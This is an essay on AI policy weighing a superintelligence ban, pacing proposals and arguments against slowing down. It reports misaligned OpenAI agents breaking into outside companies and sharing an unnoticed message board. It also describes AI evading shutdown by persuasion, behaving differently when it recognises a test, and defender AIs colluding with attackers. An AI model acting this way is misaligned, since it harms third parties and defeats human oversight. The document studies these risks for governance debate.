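Ordinary testing can't show that a superintelligence is safe. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs would imply a rate below about one in a thousand. But this holds only if the tests resemble real use and the AI doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Nor can anyone safely run thousands of tests in which a failure would mean the AI takes over the world.

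Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields. He prefers that the reason be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. He expects AI to make such proofs possible for much larger programs than today's.

Deciding what to prove may be harder than proving it. An AI with a working off switch could still avoid shutdown by persuading people not to use it. To rule that out, a proof would need a mathematical model of the people as well as facts about the program.

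The Statement's test of scientific consensus is easier to meet. Scientists might agree if a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals had correctly predicted the behavior of several new generations of models. Engineers trust new bridge designs for similar reasons. But the scientists would still be extrapolating from weaker systems to a stronger one, the step Yudkowsky and Soares distrust most. The Statement also doesn't define how much agreement counts as a broad consensus. If a tenth of experts could block a consensus, the ban might never end, but if a bare majority were enough, it could end while thousands of experts still expected a catastrophe.

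Supporters of a ban can accept that it might last a very long time. They think superintelligence shouldn't be built if nobody can give a good reason to believe it would be safe. Bostrom would answer that everyone alive today will die anyway without superintelligence, so the strength of the case for a ban depends on how large the risk is.

### If the risk is 10%

One can support a ban without being nearly certain of disaster. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, an AI must acquire goals that its developers didn't intend, those goals must conflict with human survival, the AI must be able to win, and people must fail to stop it in time. Someone who gave each of these four steps an independent 80% chance would put the total risk at 41%, and someone who gave each 56% would put it at 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the steps are not independent and that many different paths lead to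 disaster.

The bill's supporters disagree about this too. According to Fortune, Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that nobody should play such games.

The timing rules from the two previous sections show how much the starting risk matters. The table assumes a background hazard to civilization of 0.1% a year and, for people who count only those now alive, the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year.

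| Whose lives count, and how fast safety work reduces the risk | Best wait from 10% risk | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people too, 10% a year | 23 years | 39 years | 46 years |
| Future people too, 1% a year | 10 years | 170 years | 235 years |
| Only people now alive, 10% a year | 5 years | 21 years | 27 years |
| Only people now alive, 1% a year | No wait | 25 years | 90 years |

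Reducing the starting risk from 95% to 10% only halves the wait for someone who counts future generations and expects good progress on safety, so they still have a case for a long stop. The same reduction shortens the wait to a few years, or eliminates it, for someone who counts only people now alive.

An extremely strict safety standard could also defeat its own purpose. In the case at the top left, the best plan is to launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which gives civilization a 97% chance of surviving and launching successfully. Waiting for a risk of one in a million would take 115 years and reduce that chance to 89%, slightly worse than the 90% from launching immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption that the risk falls steadily. They think it will stay very high until researchers understand what they are growing, and nobody can say when that will be.

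A lower risk also makes governments less likely to agree to a treaty. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, a rival's victory at 0.2 and extinction at 0. If it has an even chance of winning, racing would be worth 0.6 on average if everyone survived. If superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone, that falls to 0.03, and almost any treaty is better. If the risk is 10%, racing is worth 0.54, and a treaty would have to be worth more than that. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes that has little reason to sign a treaty unless he also believes that superintelligence would probably kill the winner too.

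## The case for slowing the pace without stopping

Supporters of pacing want AI to keep improving, but slowly enough for safety work and oversight to keep up. Many of them work at the companies that build frontier models. They share much of the worry that motivates calls for a ban, but think a ban is unachievable or would give up too much.

They start from the fact that AI now does much of the work of building AI. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, up from a low single-digit percentage until early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the fall that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If each model helps people build the next one sooner, capabilities could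 grow faster than anyone can test and understand them.

A company that slowed down alone would mostly lose ground to its rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree. Such an agreement takes a long time to prepare. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that if nobody lays the groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to coordinate in much worse ways. Supporters of pacing therefore want to build the means of slowing down before anyone needs them.

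### An option to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It adds that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026). Its one request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

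The 2023 letter asked for an immediate six-month stop. The new one asks for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who thought a slowdown wouldn't be necessary for years could still sign it, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees wanted to slow down right away.

The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. Amodei and Pachocki signed, according to Notebookcheck, and so did Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. In its endorsement, though, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

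### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Less than two months later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter he had signed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

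Amodei also has a personal reason to worry about delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, now that researchers have models advanced enough to learn from.

Even people who care only about those alive today could favor a delay that short. Ord compares the reduction in extinction risk with the number of people who die each year. By that comparison, a two-year delay would be worthwhile to them if it lowered the risk by two percentage points.

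Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some kinds of agreement between competitors raise legal problems.
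- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and has since begun working with them. The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because companies are unlikely to honor a limit for long if they can't tell whether their rivals are honoring it.

### A law with a speed limit

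In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) turns to legislation. He rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He wants a federal law with at least these elements:

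- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they licensed, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
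- Models that passed certain thresholds of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He points out that companies have used AI for years in small research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, so a law needs to draw a line between the two. The Sanders-Casar bill relies on the vague phrase "greatly accelerate". A waiting period avoids that problem because it limits when companies may use a model, however much of the research the model does. Regulators would still have to decide which models were significantly more capable.

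Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### How much time Anthropic's own steps buy

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Constantin reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters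 against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders.

Anthropic has also promised to keep each new model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. Amodei presents this as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow.

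Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. At the rate METR measured in November, models' time horizons grow by less than 2% in three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of a race to superintelligence.

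The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters postponed the training run by six weeks but assumed that other research continued. During those weeks, researchers can still invent better training methods, run smaller experiments and improve the models they have, and the postponed run can use what they learn. They mainly lose the help that the new model would have given them.

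A rough calculation shows why this loss can be so small. If the new model would make research 6% faster, researchers who go without it for 42 days lose 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days of progress. If it would double the speed of research, they lose 21 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the delay.

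The 14-day wait would slow progress more than the six-week delay if companies kept to it, because it applies to every new model, and each late start also delays the models that follow. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

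| Wait before each new model can do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The uncertainty is large. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. The effect is limited because a company waiting to use its newest model can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

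Gould and Bostock point out that these waits fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days with a 14-day wait and by 2.1 days with a 60-day wait. Even if longer waits were as effective per day as the 60-day wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months for every model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have said 85. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. At 14 days each, the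 waits would total 84 days, and the simulations suggest the real delay would be shorter.

Supporters of the wait can answer that no company acting alone could gain much time, and that Anthropic is trying out a rule that a law could later extend to every company, with a longer wait. Lifland agrees that the practice is useful. But this justifies the 14-day wait only as a first step. If Congress passes no such law, Anthropic will have gained a few weeks at most.

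### What should a speed limit apply to?

Leicht (2026) likes the idea of choosing how fast AI develops, and he expects governments to try it soon. But he writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "the problem with getting pacing done is that no one knows what that means". He worries that governments will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details first.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested setting a minimum for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI's behavior.

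A limit on perplexity is attractive because perplexity is a number, which leaves less room for dispute than a safety case, a written argument from each company that its model is safe. But *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows that a company could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

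A perplexity limit would also cover only pretraining. Companies then train their models further to carry out tasks, and Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that this later training could turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Those models could probably build even smarter AI without breaking the limit. Researchers could also keep inventing better pretraining methods and save them for when the limit ended.

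The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would slow the experiments behind all stages of training, although a company could switch its chips back to research if the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing down creates some overhang of this kind. They support the perplexity limit anyway, because it would gain some time now and governments might keep it in place or lift it gradually.

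### Plan A

Most of these proposals would gain months, but AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A", would delay superintelligence by ten years. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, stressed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as a case for replacing the labs' voluntary promises with a treaty on computing power.

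Lifland, one of its authors, has since described the sequence he and his colleagues favor. They want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If they reached an agreement like Plan A, development would continue under joint limits. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. Each step therefore depends more on the negotiations than on a fixed date or a test score.

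*AI 2040* proposes using the extra time to prepare society and to learn how to build superintelligence safely. It says people should know how to do this with high confidence before they try. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the aim as slowing superintelligence down so that the world is ready when it comes. In the long run, people would hand many of the hardest problems to AIs that they had good reason to trust. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author conceded that making AI wise enough for this might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

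In the scenario's economic model, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI and robot production. That is about 70% a year, compared with 15% in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. If the model is anywhere near right, people could enjoy many of AI's benefits while they waited for superintelligence, so they would lose much less from the delay than from ten years without progress. They would also have to adapt to faster economic change than any society has experienced.

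A commenter on the announcement thought the scenario was weakest on politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 America's leaders will believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy must revolve around China. The commenter also thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty might simply take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. The authors say only that Plan A is plausible enough to aim for.

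Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks that making it safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and that slowing down only in the US would therefore not be enough. Delaying each model by a few months could achieve much of what is needed if Amodei is right about the difficulty, but would leave most of the danger in place if Lifland is right.

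### Do the companies gain from a slower race?

Critics also object to AI companies deciding how fast they should go, because the companies profit from the technology while the rest of the world bears much of the risk. Anthropic, for example, chose a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promise, but that doesn't make the promise strict enough.

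Amodei largely accepts this objection, which is why he wants a law. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He expects it to make many disputed decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest. The companies may still have a large say in what the law requires, just as OpenAI helped word the letter.

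Some people doubt that the companies want to slow down. In June, when Anthropic proposed a way for labs to pause together, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Tom's Hardware wondered whether the warning was marketing. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November essay. This suggests investors didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

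The delay itself also raised suspicion. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would surely expose a trick on which the chief executive had staked his reputation. A third pointed out that researchers were moving from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice whatever the reason for the delay. The embedded evaluators should be able to find out what the company's computers are doing during those weeks.

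Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on its design. If every company had to improve at the same reduced rate, the leader would stay ahead for longer. Under a fixed ceiling, rivals could catch up while the leader stood still. A waiting period like Anthropic's also falls hardest on the leader, because it covers only models that advance the frontier, and a rival could immediately use a model that matched the best existing one. But a large company can absorb the cost of audits and evaluators more easily than a small one. So the suspicion that Anthropic wants to freeze its lead is somewhat plausible for the testing rules but much less so for the waiting period.

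Critics may ask why Anthropic doesn't stop on its own if it really fears a catastrophe. One commenter defended it with a calculation. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the chance of a good outcome is about 67% if it stays in the race and 60% if it leaves.

The calculation leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects its rivals' speed. If competing with Anthropic made them hurry enough to lower the odds by more than seven points, the world would be better off without it in the race. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic makes up for this by leading a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that those practices are still woefully inadequate,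 and that by Amodei's own account a company can spread them without being in the lead. A speed limit that bound every company would weaken this objection, because Anthropic could then stay in business without speeding up its rivals as much.

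## The case against any deliberate slowdown

Opponents of any deliberate slowdown disagree about how fast AI will change the world. Accelerationists expect it to do so soon and want the benefits as early as possible. Others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and think that limiting the most capable models would do little to help society adapt. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain why AI's benefits would arrive sooner than its dangers.

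### Accelerationism

The best-known accelerationist text is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He argues that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of deaths that AI could prevent, from car crashes and pandemics to friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* comes from his next sentence, which is about people who die because someone stopped the AI that would have saved them.

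Andreessen also distrusts central control. According to Fortune (2023), he believes free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralized systems don't look out for individuals because they don't have to. A government that decided how fast AI should improve would be a central planner of the kind he opposes.

The murder charge covers people who die because AI comes late, but leaves out those who might die because it comes too soon. If blocking a cure is murder, so is releasing a lethal system that another year of testing would have fixed. Bostrom's timing model includes both kinds of death, and with real death rates, waiting comes out better unless the risk is already low or safety work makes little progress. Accelerationists therefore need a reason to think that the risk is small or that waiting wouldn't reduce it.

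Barnett is unsure whether a short pause would be good or bad, but he thinks an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good, and he fears that a short pause could become indefinite. If a six-month pause had a 10% chance of lasting 30 years, the average delay would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3.5 years, which is about seven times the planned length. An expiry date that only a new law could extend would lower that chance, but it would also remove the safeguard that Ord wants from a moratorium. Barnett has since cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

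### The dial of progress

In 2023 Mowshowitz tried to explain why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he admired, were making arguments about the dangers of AI that seemed to him bizarrely poor. He suggested that they saw society as having a single "dial of progress", which runs from a low setting where everything needs approval and little gets built to a high one where people can build houses, power plants and new technologies without asking permission.

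If society can only speed up or slow down progress as a whole, a rule against dangerous AI can't stay narrow. It will also encourage people who want to block houses and power plants, and within AI it will protect established companies while missing the real danger. Someone who believes this could argue for fast AI development even while privately thinking that one particular restriction made sense.

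Cowen had reasoned this way about Covid. In 2020 Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to catch the virus and then isolate themselves. Cowen judged the proposal by the general attitude it would encourage. He replied that governments can send only blunt messages to the public, so in practice the proposal would amount to letting the disease spread.

Mowshowitz thinks there is a lot of truth in the idea of a single dial. If he controlled it, he would turn it up as far as it realistically goes, despite the danger from AI. But he objects that people also learned to make finer distinctions during the pandemic. They came to treat outdoor gatherings differently from indoor ones and to recognize singing as especially risky, because some people kept insisting on the difference. If everyone who can tell a good rule from a bad one stays quiet, politicians have no incentive to choose the good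 one, and the belief in a single dial becomes self-fulfilling.

A reader of his essay added that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology in general. That is good evidence against the idea, taken literally, that all technology speeds up or slows down together. An accelerationist could still answer that the restrictions on nuclear power were a mistake, and that people who called for caution share the blame.

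The same dispute came up again in August 2026. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei complained that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down.

### Who rejected the calls of September 2026

Amodei published his proposal for pacing on September 12. The next day, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails" that would let the country keep its edge. Altman, who supported Amodei, rejected this reasoning and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure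 should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

Other governments were not keen on a slowdown either. Washington and Beijing each suspected that it would help the other. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the idea an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

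Trump and his advisers also disagreed about the companies' motives. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect today's leaders from newer rivals. Garekar (2026) records both complaints in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, but the same rules are unlikely both to bankrupt Anthropic and to protect it from rivals.

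Trump evidently also accepts that the government may hold back a model, at least when his own officials decide to do it. In June his administration blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because the US has no law on AI safety.

### Can each company slow down on its own?

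Sacks and two chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued instead that a company that thinks its models are dangerous should slow down without waiting for anyone else. Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He told Bloomberg that companies had a basic duty to make their own products safe, and that the labs seemed to be bargaining over that duty to get an exemption from antitrust law. He would accept transparency rules and audits, as long as the auditors were truly independent.

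Zuckerberg wrote that labs already have a strong incentive to align their agents because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) reported that Huang also wanted companies to pause an unsafe product but otherwise to "run as fast as they can". Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. His company sells chips to firms that are racing each other, so he has an obvious interest in their speed.

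Zuckerberg is right that customers punish an assistant that ignores them, but they have less reason to punish one that serves them well while harming someone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, the victims weren't the people choosing which model to buy. Delaying a finished product also shows less restraint than delaying research, because a company that holds back an agent can keep improving the model behind it.

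Sacks would let the courts handle harm to outsiders. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen product liability, with strict rules due to start on December 9. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent moderate damage, but it works less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its whole value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what removing the danger would be worth to everyone.

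Irving, who wants a slowdown, partly agrees with Sacks. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes his argument that it was no longer rational for a frontier lab to continue capabilities research, even if its rivals carried on. If one lab stopped, it would be easier for the rest to follow. He stressed that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. A company that sees little danger would gain little by giving up its lead, which is why people who expect less danger than Irving want an agreement first.

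### AI as a normal technology

Unlike the accelerationists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly through society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into applications, and getting people to adopt those applications. Methods can improve within months, but a hospital that wants to use them must still test the product, train its staff, change its routines and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Factory owners gained much less from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor than from rebuilding the factory around electric power, and the rebuilding took decades.

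If a new ability takes one year to invent, three to turn into a product and twenty to spread, doubling the time for invention would lengthen the whole process from 24 years to 25. The benefits would come a year later, while people who already had more than two decades to adapt would gain one more year. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it makes more sense to regulate how hospitals, banks and employers use AI than to limit how fast laboratories invent it.

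Narayanan also thinks that the outside world limits how fast applications can improve. In April 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in which he explained why to Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. They discuss an agent that books travel, which has to meet unusual cases before it can learn to handle them. Many of those cases turn up only in real organizations doing real work, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan also found AI tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because shopping agents act in the world, where their mistakes can be expensive.

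Amodei partly agrees. At a conference in September, he said companies might be getting only 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He still wants to slow frontier AI development because of what misaligned agents could do in the meantime.

### Resilience instead of restraint

Narayanan would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and would prepare society to cope when one does. He worries that containing weak models prevents people from learning to defend themselves. If containment then fails, the first model to escape will be a strong one, and society will have no "immune system" against it. He prefers defenses that improve along with the models, such as checks on who orders the materials for making a virus.

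He also thinks governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom over speculative risks whose probabilities nobody can state. Without some measurable sign of approaching danger, he says, the argument for such restrictions has the same structure as an argument for costly preparations in case aliens land tomorrow.

Cotra's reply is strongest on timing. Narayanan asks how long AI will take to transform the whole economy, which depends on how quickly the slowest hospitals and law firms adopt it, but Cotra asks where the first disaster could happen. Criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval, so harmful uses could spread faster than helpful ones. A lab could also use its AI mainly to build better AI, in which case slow adoption elsewhere would hardly matter until the lab had something far more powerful. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he expects AI to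 need experience in the outside world.

Narayanan expects people to use AI to protect themselves against AI, but Cotra fears that if AI systems are misaligned, the ones meant to defend people might cooperate with the attackers.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan named several results that would count against his view. The table compares them with events up to late 2026.

| Evidence that would move Narayanan | What has happened |
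|---|---|
| AI companies trust AI with broad responsibility, including leading teams and handling large sums | Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the public evidence is about programming and research, not management or money |
| Skills learned from code, games and simulations carry over to messy real work | AI has improved very fast at tasks with checkable answers, but Naam found that it handles much shorter tasks in everyday use |
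| A general personal assistant works well without special setup | Companies sell such agents, including Meta's Muse, but a launch doesn't show that they are reliable |
| Better AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders | OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, but developers have also given defenders early access to new models so that they can fix weaknesses first |

The evidence has changed most on the row about AI companies. Narayanan said that seeing AI run large parts of a lab would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic partly meets that standard. The small productivity gains in the wider economy fit his prediction that AI would spread slowly. So far, Cotra looks more right about what happens inside the labs, and Narayanan about what happens outside them.

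Cotra was less explicit about what would change her mind, but she said she would feel safer if AI turned out to need enormous amounts of data from each job it learned. Harms would then probably show up first in small forms, and people would have many chances to respond.

The July attack partly supports each of them. It did limited damage and gave people a warning, as Narayanan would expect. But OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and *The Pacing of the Frontier* notes that the company discovered this only after the break-in. Narayanan had said that if no warning came in time, the most likely reason would be that people weren't measuring the right things. That defends his theory but offers little reassurance to people who rely on labs to notice warnings.

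He doesn't rule out every pause. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI could already guide random high school students through making smallpox. He called pausing AI one of the least effective responses and preferred to control the materials. When she pressed him, he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't turn to equally good open models.

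### Three claims behind the employees' letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter gave few reasons for its request. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, supplied an argument with three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good response. Fist, Khan and colleagues give opponents some material but don't rebut the argument. They find support for the first claim, can't rule out the other two, and favor preparing.

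**Automation of AI research is near.** Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, its models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The result is striking, but the comparison was very small and Anthropic ran it on its own models. Experts disagree about the larger trend. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, some saw AI research by AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

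Even nearly complete automation may not make progress explosive. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. If researchers spent half their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, automating everything else would only double the speed. When Fist and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress, but Epoch AI's independent benchmark did not. They also relied on METR's older, slower estimate of how fast AI is improving. METR's November figure and its investigation of Anthropic make the claim that progress has sped up considerably stronger than it was in August.

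**Automation is dangerous.** Fist and colleagues describe three dangers: AI could help attackers before defenders are ready, escape its developers' control, or give one company far more power than everyone else. The evidence for the first danger differs by field. Developers can let defenders use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get it. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, point out that biological vulnerabilities can't be fixed so easily, and AI can already design working virus genomes. Narayanan's immune system may therefore protect computers much better than people.

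The July attack is real evidence about loss of control, but only about what today's models do under today's supervision. The concern about power is more speculative. It starts from the observation that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress sped up tenfold, the same delay would put the public ten times as far behind.

**The option to slow down is a good response.** Fist and colleagues find the letter vague on this point, so they propose their own version. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into spreading existing AI or making further automation safe. Progress could still be much faster than today. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter, similarly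 said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate well above the present one.

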